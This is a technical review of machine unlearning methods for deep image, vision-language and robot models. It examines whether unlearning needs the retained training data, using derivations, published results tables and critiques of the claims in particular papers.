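# Machine unlearning in deep networks without the retained data

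## What unlearning is and what the retained data do in it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. The demand comes partly from laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which give people a right to have their data erased. A model can hold traces of the data after the files are deleted. Developers also want to remove the influence of mislabelled, poisoned or copyrighted material that was accidentally included in a training set. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building. When an employee resigns, the operator has to remove the person's face from the model as well as switch off their access.

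The sure way to remove the influence of data from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without that data. Retraining a large neural network for every request takes too much compute, so most researchers look for a less compute-intensive edit to the existing model. For deep networks, nearly all of these edits also involve training on some of the data that should stay. Whether unlearning requires this retained data is much easier to determine for simple models than for deep ones.

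The *forget set* contains the training examples whose influence unlearning should remove. The *retain set* contains all the other training examples. A *retain buffer* is a small stored part of the retain set that a method uses during unlearning. The *retrained reference* is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, the standard for judging unlearned models.

*Class unlearning* removes every example of one or more classes, such as all the photographs of one person, while *random-sample unlearning* removes examples scattered over many classes, such as 5,000 assorted pictures out of 50,000. A reference model retrained without a class cannot classify images as belonging to it. A model retrained without a few scattered pictures of cats and trucks can still learn both classes from the remaining pictures, so it classifies most of the deleted ones correctly. Cheng and colleagues note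 that some researchers use "forgetting" to mean the lowest possible performance on the forget set, regardless of what a retrained model would do. That goal makes sense for offensive content, but for privacy the usual aim is to match the retrained reference.

A developer may lack the retained data because it deleted them after training, or because they belong to someone else, as when a company adapts a model that another firm trained. Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, point to the cost of storing large training sets and the privacy risk of keeping them. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BID-LoRA*, go further and read the GDPR and CCPA as forbidding storage of the full retain set when the data are sensitive. On that reading, an unlearning method is somewhat self-defeating if it must keep everyone else's records to honour one person's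 deletion request.

### Gradient ascent

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so as to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong those outputs are. At each step it moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient ascent on the forget set runs this backwards. It computes the gradient g_f of the loss on the forget set and moves the weights along it:

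w → w + η g_f

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step length. The method is attractive because it needs only the model and the forget set.

Gradient ascent on the forget set can damage retained knowledge because a network does not store each example in separate weights. The weights that help it recognise a cat in the forget set also help it recognise the cats it should still know. If g_r and g_f are the gradients of the loss on the retain and forget sets, a small ascent step with step size η changes the retain loss by about η times their inner product. When the two gradients point in similar directions, this product is positive and the retain loss rises. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) reports that this alignment is low when the forget set is a class but high when it is a random 10% of the data. It is also high on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model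 must forget facts about invented authors.

The damage is also uneven. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images, sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader groups. If a model forgets one class, the others in its group are the ones at risk, and Cheng and colleagues warn that an average over the whole retain set can hide the damage.

The common remedy is to alternate ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained examples. Repairing the damage from ascent is the most familiar use of retained data, but it does not always work. *UNO* (2025), a study of unlearning in generative models, found that the alternating version also caused catastrophic forgetting. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tested plain ascent and the alternating version on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, with forget sets of several sizes and kinds. Most runs either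 barely changed the model or broke it. When the forget set was ten random pictures, some runs of plain ascent appeared to succeed, but getting that result required knowing in advance which learning rate to use and when to stop.

### The Newton step

A better step would aim at the retrained reference. Let w be the trained weights and w_r the weights that retraining would give. Let H_r be the Hessian on the retain set, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Gradients and Hessians here are sums over examples, not averages. Since w_r minimises the retain loss, the retain gradient is zero there. A first-order Taylor expansion of that gradient around w gives

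0 ≈ g_r + H_r (w_r − w), and so w_r ≈ w − H_r^(-1) g_r.

This is Newton's method applied to the retain loss, and as it stands it uses the retained data twice, once for the gradient and once for the Hessian. But w is itself an optimum for the full training set, so the total gradient at w is zero. That means g_r + g_f = 0, or g_r = −g_f. Substituting,

w_r ≈ w + H_r^(-1) g_f.

Ahmed and colleagues start from this form, with some random noise added for privacy, and try to estimate the Hessian from the forget set. Because g_f comes from the forget set, the step needs only the Hessian from the retained data.

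Suppose we fit a single number w to 2, 4 and 9, with half the squared error as the loss on each. The best fit is the mean, 5. After deleting 9, the answer should be 3. At w = 5 the gradients of the three examples are 3, 1 and −4, so the retained examples give g_r = 4 and the deleted one gives g_f = −4. Each example has second derivative 1, so the two retained examples give H_r = 2. The Newton step gives 5 + (−4)/2 = 3, which is exact because the second-order Taylor expansion of a quadratic loss has no remainder.

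Gradient ascent also starts in the right direction, since it adds a multiple of −4 to 5 and so lowers w. But nothing in the forget set shows that it should stop at 3. At w = 3 the forget gradient is −6, larger in magnitude than at the start, so ascent continues past 3 in growing steps. A single step with η = 1/2 would reach 3, but 1/2 is one over the number of retained examples. If the training data had been 3, 4, 4 and 9, the fit would still be 5 and the forget set 9, but the right answer would be 11/3. The model and the forget set are the same in both cases, so the right answer can't be determined from them alone. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) turns this obstacle into general impossibility proofs.

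*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single gradient ascent step of carefully chosen size unlearns successfully in linear models and in a simple kind of two-layer network.

With many weights, the direction of the step matters as well as its size. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gauss-Newton matrix G, a close relative of the Hessian. If the weights move by a small amount d, the divergence between the model's old and new output probabilities on the retain set is about ½ dᵀG d. Unlike plain ascent, multiplying g_f by the inverse of G therefore shortens the step in directions where retained outputs are sensitive and lengthens it where they are not.

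### Convex and non-convex losses

The example has a convex loss, so every local minimum is a global one. Linear models usually have convex losses. The Newton step is exact for quadratic losses, and its error has a proved bound for other well-behaved convex losses. But *Certified Machine Unlearning in HD* finds that in high-dimensional generalised linear models, a single Newton step is unreliable even for deleting one example, while two steps are enough for deleting a few. The second step is a problem without the retained data, because it needs g_r at the new weights, where g_r = −g_f no longer holds.

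Deep networks have non-convex losses, and several parts of the derivation no longer hold. Training stops short of an exact optimum, often on purpose, so g_r + g_f is not zero and the substitution introduces an error. At an exact optimum, the two gradients are opposite, and a small enough ascent step would *lower* the retain loss, as moving from 5 towards 3 does. The positive alignment that *Retain-Neutral Surrogates* reports does not contradict this, because it can arise only away from an exact optimum.

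The training loss also has many minima, so two training runs on the same data with different random starting weights end with different final weights. The retrained reference is therefore a spread of possible models. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, observe that the standard formal guarantees assume a unique minimiser or a unique long-run distribution, which complex models may not have. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues deal with the spread by comparing the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones.

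The Hessian also causes problems in deep networks. Each of its eigenvalues is the curvature of the retain loss along one direction, and the Newton step divides the gradient's component in that direction by the eigenvalue. Unlike in a convex problem, some eigenvalues can be negative, and in those directions the step moves toward a maximum of the loss. Eigenvalues near zero make the step very large, and eigenvalues of exactly zero leave it undefined. In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) found many zero eigenvalues in a small image network at the end of training, and they argue that this is normal for trained networks.

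The usual fix is damping, which replaces H_r with H_r + λI and so raises every eigenvalue by λ. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) use damping to prove an error bound without assuming convexity. They need λ to exceed the size of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and they also cap the size of the weights during training. Bui and colleagues show that with too little damping, the step stays so large that it wrecks the model. Too much damping removes the information from the retained data, because as λ grows, the damped step approaches g_f/λ, which is plain gradient ascent with a short step.

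### Measuring the result

The simplest measures are accuracies on the forget set, the retain set and a test set of examples the model never trained on. Interpreting them requires comparing them with the retrained reference's accuracies, as two experiments in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) show. One experiment removed 5,000 random pictures from CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and the other removed one person from a set of face photographs of ten people. The table gives the accuracies from both experiments in per cent; for the faces, the test figure covers only the nine remaining people.

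| | Random: retain | Random: test | Random: forget | Class: retain | Class: test | Class: forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.29 | 80.80 | 98.34 | 100.00 | 87.67 | 99.74 |
| Retrained reference | 98.61 | 80.61 | 81.24 | 99.94 | 82.67 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 97.50 | 79.54 | 96.32 | 88.09 | 76.67 | 0.80 |

The right forget accuracy is zero for the class but about 81% for the random pictures, the same as on test pictures. A method that pushed accuracy on the random pictures to zero would have failed. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that, for a random forget set of 5,000, the probability that the retrained model's forget and test accuracies differ by three points or more is at most about 1 in 4,000. Gradient ascent hardly changed accuracy on the random pictures. It nearly erased the person, but it also lowered accuracy by twelve points on the faces it should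 have kept.

Matching accuracies do not prove that the data are gone. Li and colleagues' own method, which trains on retained data, brought forget accuracy on the random pictures to 82.25%, within about a point of the reference. But a strong membership inference attack, which tests whether an example was in the training data, still scored 0.749 against this method, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

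Relearning time is the number of passes over the forget set that a model needs to learn it again. If an unlearned model relearns the set much faster than the retrained reference, it has kept some information about it. Hsu and colleagues add a subtler check. They alter forgotten pictures imperceptibly and look for versions that the unlearned model still classifies correctly but a retrained model does not. On CIFAR-10, they found such versions for over 7% of the forgotten pictures.

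### Levels of access

Unlearning methods differ in the data available when the deletion request arrives. Some have the full retain set. Others have only a retain buffer, a subset of it that can still be large. Rachapudi and colleagues assume a buffer of at least 10% of the retain set, or about 100,000 pictures for a training set of a million. A method with neither may use *surrogate data*, which are real or generated examples that stand in for the retain set, or *stored summaries*, such as a Hessian or gradients computed while the training data were still available.

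A method is *retain-free* if it uses no retained examples at deletion time, even if it relies on surrogates or summaries. Some papers call their setting *source-free* or *zero-shot*, meaning that the original training data are unavailable, but the reader can't tell from those names what the method receives instead. Ahmed and colleagues use "source-free" for a method that receives the trained model and the forget set.

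The strictest setting is *forget-only* unlearning. Radić and colleagues define it to exclude retained data, training logs, checkpoints, gradients and any other statistics, except whatever the model itself already stores. Under this exception, a model with its entire training set encoded in its weights would qualify, and unlearning from it would be easy because one could decode the data, remove the forget set and retrain.

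## How established methods for ResNets and transformers depend on retained data

The best-known unlearning methods for deep image models, including SCRUB, SalUn and GS-LoRA, train on retained examples while they unlearn. The BID-LoRA paper argues that no method for such networks can work without them. But a method that uses retained data might still work with far fewer retained examples, or with none. Testing this requires removing the retained data and changing nothing else.

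### SCRUB

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues introduced SCRUB in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023). SCRUB starts with two copies of the trained model, a fixed teacher and a student. It trains the student to match the teacher's outputs on the retain set and to differ from them on the forget set. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit.

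Let p_0(x) be the teacher's output probabilities for an example x, and p_w(x) the student's. As *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets it out, SCRUB alternates between two steps:

Max-step, on the forget set: raise the average of KL(p_0(x) ‖ p_w(x)).

Min-step, on the retain set: lower the average of α KL(p_0(x) ‖ p_w(x)) + γ ℓ(x, w).

Here ℓ is the ordinary training loss, and α and γ are weights. Both terms of the min-step use retained data. SCRUB alternates single passes over the forget set and the retain set, starting with the forget set, then makes several extra passes over the retain set to repair any remaining damage. The stopping rule also uses retained data, since training stops once the error on the forget set has risen without raising the error on the retain set.

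By default, SCRUB makes the error on the forget set as high as it can. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that, for privacy requests, SCRUB adds a "rewinding" procedure that brings this error back down.

Without the min-step, SCRUB would be close to gradient ascent. A trained network is usually almost certain about its own training examples, so the teacher gives nearly all its probability to the correct label y. The KL divergence that SCRUB raises on the forget set is then roughly −log p_w(y), the standard classification loss, which gradient ascent also raises. SCRUB without retained data would therefore probably fail in the same ways as gradient ascent, though this is inferred from the formula and would need a test to confirm it.

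### SalUn and GS-LoRA

SalUn, from Fan, Liu and colleagues' *SalUn* (2023), builds a mask that marks some weights as salient and then trains only those weights. Later papers disagree about which data the mask comes from, and Rachapudi and colleagues give both answers in the same paper. In their review of earlier work, they describe SalUn as finding the weights most relevant to the forgotten examples, which takes only the forget set. But when they argue that retained data is necessary, they list SalUn among the methods that compute saliency from the retain set. The first description fits the method's purpose better, because SalUn updates the weights it marks, and marking those that matter most to the retain set would target the wrong weights.

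The training step needs retained data on either account. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) describes a step of this kind, in which the masked model trains on a merged dataset. Retained examples keep their true labels y, and each forget example gets a label ỹ drawn at random. The objective is to lower

Σ over the retain set of ℓ(x, y) + Σ over the forget set of ℓ(x, ỹ).

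The first sum uses the retained data. Without it, only the mask would protect retained knowledge, and it would do so imperfectly because the two sets rely on many of the same weights. The second sum is at least safer than gradient ascent, because a loss on random labels cannot fall below zero, which limits how far training can reduce it.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues introduced GS-LoRA, a method for transformers, in *Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2024). It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the resources needed to fine-tune a large model. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, called an adapter, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

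The GS-LoRA objective combines a forgetting loss on the classes to remove, a training loss on retained data (replayed examples from the remaining classes), and a "group sparse" penalty on the size of each adapter. The penalty shrinks many adapters almost to nothing, so that the edit changes few layers. In face-recognition transformers with 6, 12 and 18 layers, Zhao and colleagues found that the changes were sparse and that the deeper layers held more class-specific information.

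The follow-up paper, *Practical Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2025), partly tests the dependence on retained data. It reports that the newer version, GS-LoRA++, effectively reduces forgetting in remaining classes whose examples are missing from the replay. Examples of other remaining classes were still available, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with no retained data.

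In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods, including SCRUB and SalUn, on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They used the settings from each method's original paper. The table gives percentage accuracies after removing a whole class of 5,000 images and after removing 1,000 images scattered across all classes.

| | Class: retain | Class: test | Class: forget | Scattered: retain | Scattered: test | Scattered: forget |
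|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 100.00 | 84.15 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 92.93 | 90.10 |
| SCRUB | 100.00 | 83.58 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 93.26 | 100.00 |
| SalUn | 100.00 | 84.33 | 3.48 | 100.00 | 92.64 | 98.60 |

With retained data, both methods come close to the reference when the forget set is a whole class. When the forget set is scattered pictures, they preserve the retain set perfectly but forget very little. SCRUB leaves forget accuracy at 100%, the same as before unlearning. Training on other pictures of the same classes may hinder forgetting, although settings tuned for this case might do better. The comparison does not include either method without its retained data, so it cannot show how much those data contribute to the perfect retention.

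### BID-LoRA

Rachapudi and colleagues designed BID-LoRA for models that must repeatedly learn new classes and forget old ones, such as a face-recognition system whose users come and go. It attaches three adapters to the attention layers of a vision transformer, the layers that pass information between different parts of the picture. A layer with input x then computes

h = Wx + s (B_ret A_ret + B_new A_new + B_f A_f) x,

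where W is frozen and s is a scaling factor. The three adapters are for retaining, learning and forgetting. Each has its own loss, and each loss changes only its own adapter and the output nodes of its own classes. Together they contain about 5% of the model's parameters. After training, BID-LoRA merges them into W.

BID-LoRA's forget loss acts on embeddings, the vectors that the network computes just before its final classification. The method averages the embeddings of each retained class to get a centroid c_i, then looks for the unit vector d that minimises the largest dot product d·c_i, so that d points away from all the retained classes. The "escape point" t = λd lies far out in that direction, and the loss is the mean squared distance between t and the embeddings of the forget examples. Minimising this loss moves the embeddings of all the forgotten classes towards the same point, where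 the classifier cannot tell the classes apart.

The retain loss is the usual classification loss on the buffer plus a penalty for moving the buffer's embeddings away from those produced by a frozen copy of the model. BID-LoRA therefore uses retained data in both the retain loss and the centroids.

The method depends only weakly on retained data through the centroids. At λ = 0, the escape point is the origin regardless of the retained classes, so the forget loss needs no retained data. Rachapudi and colleagues tested this setting and found that forgetting was less complete, with forget accuracy of 8.80% compared with 0.53% at λ = 10. Retain accuracy was slightly higher, at 78.57% compared with 77.14%. Both runs still used the retain loss.

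The main test uses CIFAR-100 and has six tasks. The model is first trained on classes 0 to 29. In each task it forgets the ten oldest classes, retains the other twenty and learns ten new ones, so it covers classes 10 to 39 after the first task and 60 to 89 after the sixth. The buffer holds 10% of the retain set. Forget accuracy stayed below 1% throughout. Accuracy on the retained and new classes together fell from 76.03% after the first task to 73.51% after the sixth. Models trained directly on the same thirty classes reached 78.89% and 79.16%.

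A separate experiment varied the size of the buffer. The accuracies are in per cent.

| Buffer, as a share of the retain set | Forget | Retain | New | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 68.00 | 81.74 | 72.58 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 70.00 | 71.05 | 70.35 |
| 30% | 0.00 | 66.00 | 79.11 | 70.37 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 65.00 | 79.96 | 69.98 |

Removing nine tenths of the retained data lowered retain accuracy by three points and made training ten times faster. Retain accuracy was highest with half the data, which suggests that random variation between runs is about as large as the effect of removing data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the smallest buffer still held about 50 images of each retained class.

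The experiment has no run with 0% of the retained data, and its other results are a poor guide to what such a run would show. Reducing the data from 100% to 10% makes the retain loss a noisier estimate of the same quantity, but reducing it to zero removes the loss, which is the only term that keeps the retained embeddings in place.

In another experiment, Rachapudi and colleagues trained all three adapters and then switched them off one at a time. Without the retain adapter, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 84.09% to 0.23%. The other two adapters evidently do severe damage on their own, but they had trained alongside a retain adapter that compensated for it, so nothing penalised them for the damage. The result shows that the finished model needs its retain adapter, but not how a model trained without one would turn out, perhaps with a weaker forget loss or an earlier stop.

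### The claim that retained data are unavoidable

Rachapudi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the retain buffer is "fundamentally unavoidable" in classification and face recognition. In ordinary training, every weight responds both to the examples that will later be removed and to those that will stay, so they argue that nobody can separate the two influences without the retained data.

The premise is true, and it explains why gradient ascent causes damage. But the conclusion does not follow, because a method can use information about the retained data without access to the data themselves. The Newton step, for example, needs the retained data only to compute their Hessian, which a developer could in principle do before deleting them. A simpler example is BID-LoRA's escape direction, which depends on the retained pictures only through one centroid per class, so twenty stored vectors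 could replace the buffer in that part of the method, at least for the first task. The trained model also provides information about the retained data, since it was trained largely on them.

Rachapudi and colleagues write that all established unlearning methods for non-convex models critically rely on retained data. They count just two attempts to get around the need for data. UNSIR damages a class with noise and then repairs the model on retained examples. Ahmed and colleagues estimate the Hessian of the retained data, but Rachapudi and colleagues describe this method as limited to convex losses and linear classifiers.

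Several of their examples do not show dependence on retained data. They cite elastic weight consolidation, which scores how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. It needs old data only to compute the scores, and their own literature review calls it "exemplar-free". They also hold that methods for continual learning and unlearning "universally depend" on retained data, and mention in support that one uses mnemonic codes and another task embeddings, neither of which are retained examples. A third method in the list, CLPU-DER++, does replay stored examples, but it forgets by deleting a temporary network kept separate for that purpose, and the literature review describes it as forgetting "without original data".

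UnCLe, by Adhikari and colleagues, is the most direct counterexample to the claim that unlearning in deep networks requires retained data. It trains a hypernetwork, which takes the embedding of a task and outputs the weights of another network for that task. To forget a task, UnCLe trains the hypernetwork to output random noise for it. The literature review describes this as "data-free unlearning", and the hypernetwork is non-convex, like other deep models.

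The six-task comparison also includes UnCLe. Its retain accuracy is 2.7 points above BID-LoRA's on the first task and between 0.8 and 1.7 points below it on the other five. Membership inference detects UnCLe's forgotten data more easily, with scores of up to 0.67, compared with at most 0.57 for BID-LoRA and an ideal of 0.5. Rachapudi and colleagues point out that UnCLe can forget only whole tasks, and only in a model built around a hypernetwork from the start. An operator with an ordinary trained transformer cannot use it. This supports a narrower claim, that forgetting without retained data is hard in models whose designers did not plan for it. Rachapudi and colleagues come close to saying this when they make an exception for networks with modular pathways.

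They also make an exception for generative models, citing FLAT, which makes language models forget without retained text, and ESD, which removes concepts from image generators using samples that the model produces itself. Language models and image generators are deep networks with non-convex losses, so non-convexity can't be the reason retained data is unavoidable. The reason would have to be something about classification, which they don't identify.

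The argument ends with a weaker claim, that no viable approach avoids retained data in non-convex deep learning "without compromising retention performance". Experiments can test this claim by measuring how much retention performance is lost. Rachapudi and colleagues plan to do so, and list reducing the buffer from 10% to zero as their first item of future work.

### Experiments that delete the retain term

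Three studies from 2026 each removed the part of an unlearning method that protects retained knowledge and measured the effect. All three used models that combine vision and language, and two of those models control robots.

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) present HFRU, a method for models that answer questions about pictures, in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They tested it on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. In one experiment, the model had to forget three of ten public figures from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. In another, it had to forget dogs and elephants but keep the other five categories of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

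HFRU changes only the part of the model that processes images, and does so in two stages. In the first, the model trains on forget pictures with false descriptions, such as a dog described as a rabbit, mixed with correctly described retained pictures. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each question and shifts towards those that earn the most reward. On forget pictures, it loses reward for naming the forgotten concept and gains reward for a vaguer answer, such as "animal". On retained pictures, it earns a reward if its answer contains the right name, and the deletion experiment removes this reward.

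The table gives percentage accuracy on retained pictures. Some questions, in their original wording or a paraphrase, required the model to produce the name. Others required a yes or no answer to whether the picture showed a given person or object.

| | Faces: original | Faces: paraphrase | Faces: yes/no | Objects: original | Objects: paraphrase | Objects: yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80.57 | 81.14 | 99.29 | 95.69 | 93.84 | 90.15 |
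| After the first stage | 90.71 | 87.43 | 75.14 | 95.57 | 91.75 | 91.38 |
| Full HFRU | 99.71 | 99.57 | 99.29 | 99.51 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
| HFRU without the retain reward | 80.57 | 83.29 | 85.43 | 95.81 | 93.84 | 89.66 |

Jia and colleagues compare the last two rows and conclude that the retain reward is essential for preserving what the model knows. Without it, accuracy on the original question falls from 99.71% to 80.57% on faces and from 99.51% to 95.81% on objects. But the model also scored 80.57% on faces before any unlearning, and its object score without the reward is within half a point of where it started. The model therefore largely keeps its original ability without the reward, and most of the difference arises because training with the reward makes it better at naming the retained people and objects than it was before unlearning.

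The exception is the yes/no question about faces, where accuracy fell from 99.29% before unlearning to 85.43%. This drop is hard to interpret because the right answer for a retained picture was always "yes", so a model that had become less likely to answer "yes" would score lower even if it recognised the faces as well as before. The first stage also trained on retained pictures in every run, so the experiment shows the effect of having less retained data but not of having none.

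*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) comes closer to a test of SCRUB. The aim was to remove an unwanted behaviour, such as reaching for the wrong object, from OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns a camera image and an instruction into robot arm movements. The retain term adds the ordinary loss on retained examples to the KL divergence from the original model, as in SCRUB's min-step. The forget terms raise the loss on the forget set and push the model's outputs away from the original ones.

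The table shows their results with and without the retain term, and the results of some other variants. A higher forget score means more complete forgetting, and a higher retain score means better performance on retained examples. Task success is the percentage of tasks the robot completed.

| | Forget score | Retain score | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93 | 91 | 78 |
| Without the retain term | 95 | 80 | 64 |
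| Without early stopping | 95 | 82 | 66 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 96 | 78 | 62 |
| Learning rate ten times lower | 87 | 94 | 80 |
| Gradient ascent | 93 | 60 | 40 |

Deleting the retain term lowered task success by 14 points, a serious loss for a robot, but the method still did far better than gradient ascent. This may be partly because it edits only selected layers. However, it selects those layers partly by their gradients on retained data, and a separate loss keeps the model's internal features stable on retained examples. Ranjan and Polyzou do not say they disabled either of these, so this run too probably benefited somewhat from retained data.

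The other rows suggest that the loss might be partly avoidable. Removing the retain term did about as much harm as training for too long or with too high a learning rate, and in each case the model also forgot slightly more than under the full method. We would expect this if the retain term largely limits how much training changes the model. A lower learning rate does the same without retained data. With the retain term in place, lowering the learning rate raised the retain score to 94 but reduced the forget score. Ranjan and Polyzou report no run that combines a lower learning rate with no retain term, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the retained data from that of gentler training.

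Deleting the retain term did the least harm in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). The paper aims to remove a behavior of robot models that it calls state hallucination. For instance, the robot closes its gripper on empty air and then moves to the destination as if it were holding the object. The paper's method, SOUL, uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. SOUL picks five features that are strongest when the robot hallucinates and five that are strongest when it succeeds. The forget loss is the average squared activation of the first group during failed attempts, and the retain term rewards activation of the second group during successful ones.

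In simulation, SOUL raised the share of attempts that succeeded without any hallucination from 27.5% to 52.2%, averaged over two robot models. Without the retain term, it raised the share to 48.3%. Gradient ascent on the failed attempts lowered overall success from 26.0% to zero in one model and from 41.9% to 4.8% in the other. Lee and colleagues still used successful attempts to choose the features, so their method is not forget-only even without the retain term. The attempts were new recordings of the robot at work rather than training examples, so they count as surrogate data in this report. SOUL corrects a behaviour without removing the influence of any particular training data.

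The design of the forget loss may explain why deleting the retain term did so little damage in SOUL. A squared activation can't go below zero, so once the five features are inactive, changing the model further can't lower the loss. Gradient ascent has no such limit, and neither do the forget terms in *VLA-Forget*, where deleting the retain term did much more damage. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the studies differ in many other ways. If it is right, the need for retained data depends partly on how a method forgets.

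Training on retained data does not guarantee success. Jia and colleagues tested gradient difference, a version of gradient ascent that also trains on retained examples. On faces, after either gradient difference or plain gradient ascent, the model could not name any retained person when asked the original question. On objects, accuracy on the retained categories was 6.77% with gradient difference and 8.13% with plain gradient ascent.

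## UNSIR: damaging a class with noise, then repairing the model

UNSIR works without the forget set but still needs some of the retain set, although Rachapudi and colleagues count it as an attempt to get around the need for data. Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021) designed UNSIR ("Unlearning by Selective Impair and Repair") in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* for a setting they call *zero-glance*. In this setting, a company deletes a person's pictures as soon as the person asks, and only then removes their influence from its face-recognition model. By that time it has the trained model, the label of the class to forget and a sample of the retain set. In forget-only unlearning, the forget set is available but the retain set is not.

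UNSIR therefore cannot show that unlearning is possible without retained data, but its experiments show how many retained examples the method needs and what purpose they serve.

### The noise and the two training steps

UNSIR starts from a picture N of random pixels, the same size as the model's usual inputs. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to minimise

−ℓ(N, y) + λ‖N‖,

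where y is the label of the class to forget, ℓ(N, y) is the model's classification loss on N under that label, and λ is 0.1. The first term turns N into a picture that the model confidently assigns to some other class. Tarun and colleagues call this *error-maximising noise*. The second term keeps the pixel values small, because otherwise the model could come to associate the class with large values. If there are several classes to forget, UNSIR learns separate noise for each.

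The *impair* step trains the model at a high learning rate for one epoch, a single pass over the data, on a mixture of noise labelled y and retained examples with their true labels. The *repair* step trains for one more epoch on the retained examples alone, usually at a lower rate. Both steps lower an ordinary training loss, so UNSIR, like SalUn, avoids the unbounded objective of gradient ascent.

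To see what training on the noise does, suppose a linear classifier scores each class k by the dot product w_k·x and chooses the class with the highest score. The optimisation pushes N in the direction w_j − w_y, where j is the retained class to which the classifier assigns the noise. Training on N with the label y then adds a multiple of N to w_y and subtracts nearly the same multiple from w_j. This moves the two vectors towards each other, so the classifier starts to confuse the two classes. The noise therefore harms a retained class about as much as the forgotten one, unless the retained examples in the mixture counteract it.

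### Why UNSIR needs whole classes

UNSIR can work after the pictures in the forget set are deleted because the noise depends on that set only through the label y. For the same reason, it cannot make a model forget scattered examples. If 500 of 5,000 cat pictures must be forgotten, the label "cat" does not distinguish them from the other 4,500. Training on noise labelled "cat" would damage the whole class, while the retained cats in the mixture would retrain the model on it. Tarun and colleagues therefore exclude random samples and parts of a class from the method's scope.

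*LoTUS* (2025), which uses UNSIR as a baseline, describes the noise as generated from the forget samples. A version that did this would need the forget set, so it would no longer be zero-glance.

### Results on convolutional networks and a vision transformer

Tarun and colleagues used 1,000 retained pictures per class for CIFAR-10 (a fifth of those available), 50 per class for CIFAR-100 (a tenth), and 100 per person for a set of 100 people from VGGFace2. The table gives some of their results as percentage accuracies. AllCNN is a small network made up of convolutional layers. The retrained reference's forget accuracy was zero in every case.

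| Model and data | Classes forgotten | Retain: original | Retain: retrained reference | Retain: UNSIR | Forget: original | Forget: UNSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 77.86 | 78.32 | 71.06 | 81.01 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 79.36 | 91.39 | 82.86 | 77.58 | 0.00 |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 82.64 | 85.90 | 73.90 | 91.02 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 20 | 77.88 | 79.73 | 75.38 | 82.84 | 0.00 |
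| ResNet-18, faces | 1 | 80.63 | 80.42 | 72.79 | 94.00 | 3.00 |
| Vision transformer, faces | 1 | 91.53 | 92.45 | 82.90 | 74.22 | 4.81 |
| Vision transformer, faces | 20 | 91.52 | 93.70 | 85.21 | 91.30 | 26.00 |
| Vision transformer, faces | 60 | 90.97 | 93.35 | 87.82 | 91.82 | 8.48 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these runs removed the forgotten classes completely, but retain accuracy was between 4 and 12 points lower than the reference's. After forgetting seven classes, the model's retain accuracy rose from 79.36% to 82.86%, but the retrained reference reached 91.39%, since telling three classes apart is easier than telling ten apart. Tarun and colleagues compare UNSIR mainly with the original model, which makes this result look like an improvement.

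The vision transformer did worse on both counts. After unlearning 20 people, it still recognised them in about a quarter of their pictures. The learning rates may partly explain this, since the impair step used 0.0001 for the transformer and 0.01 for ResNet-18 on the same faces.

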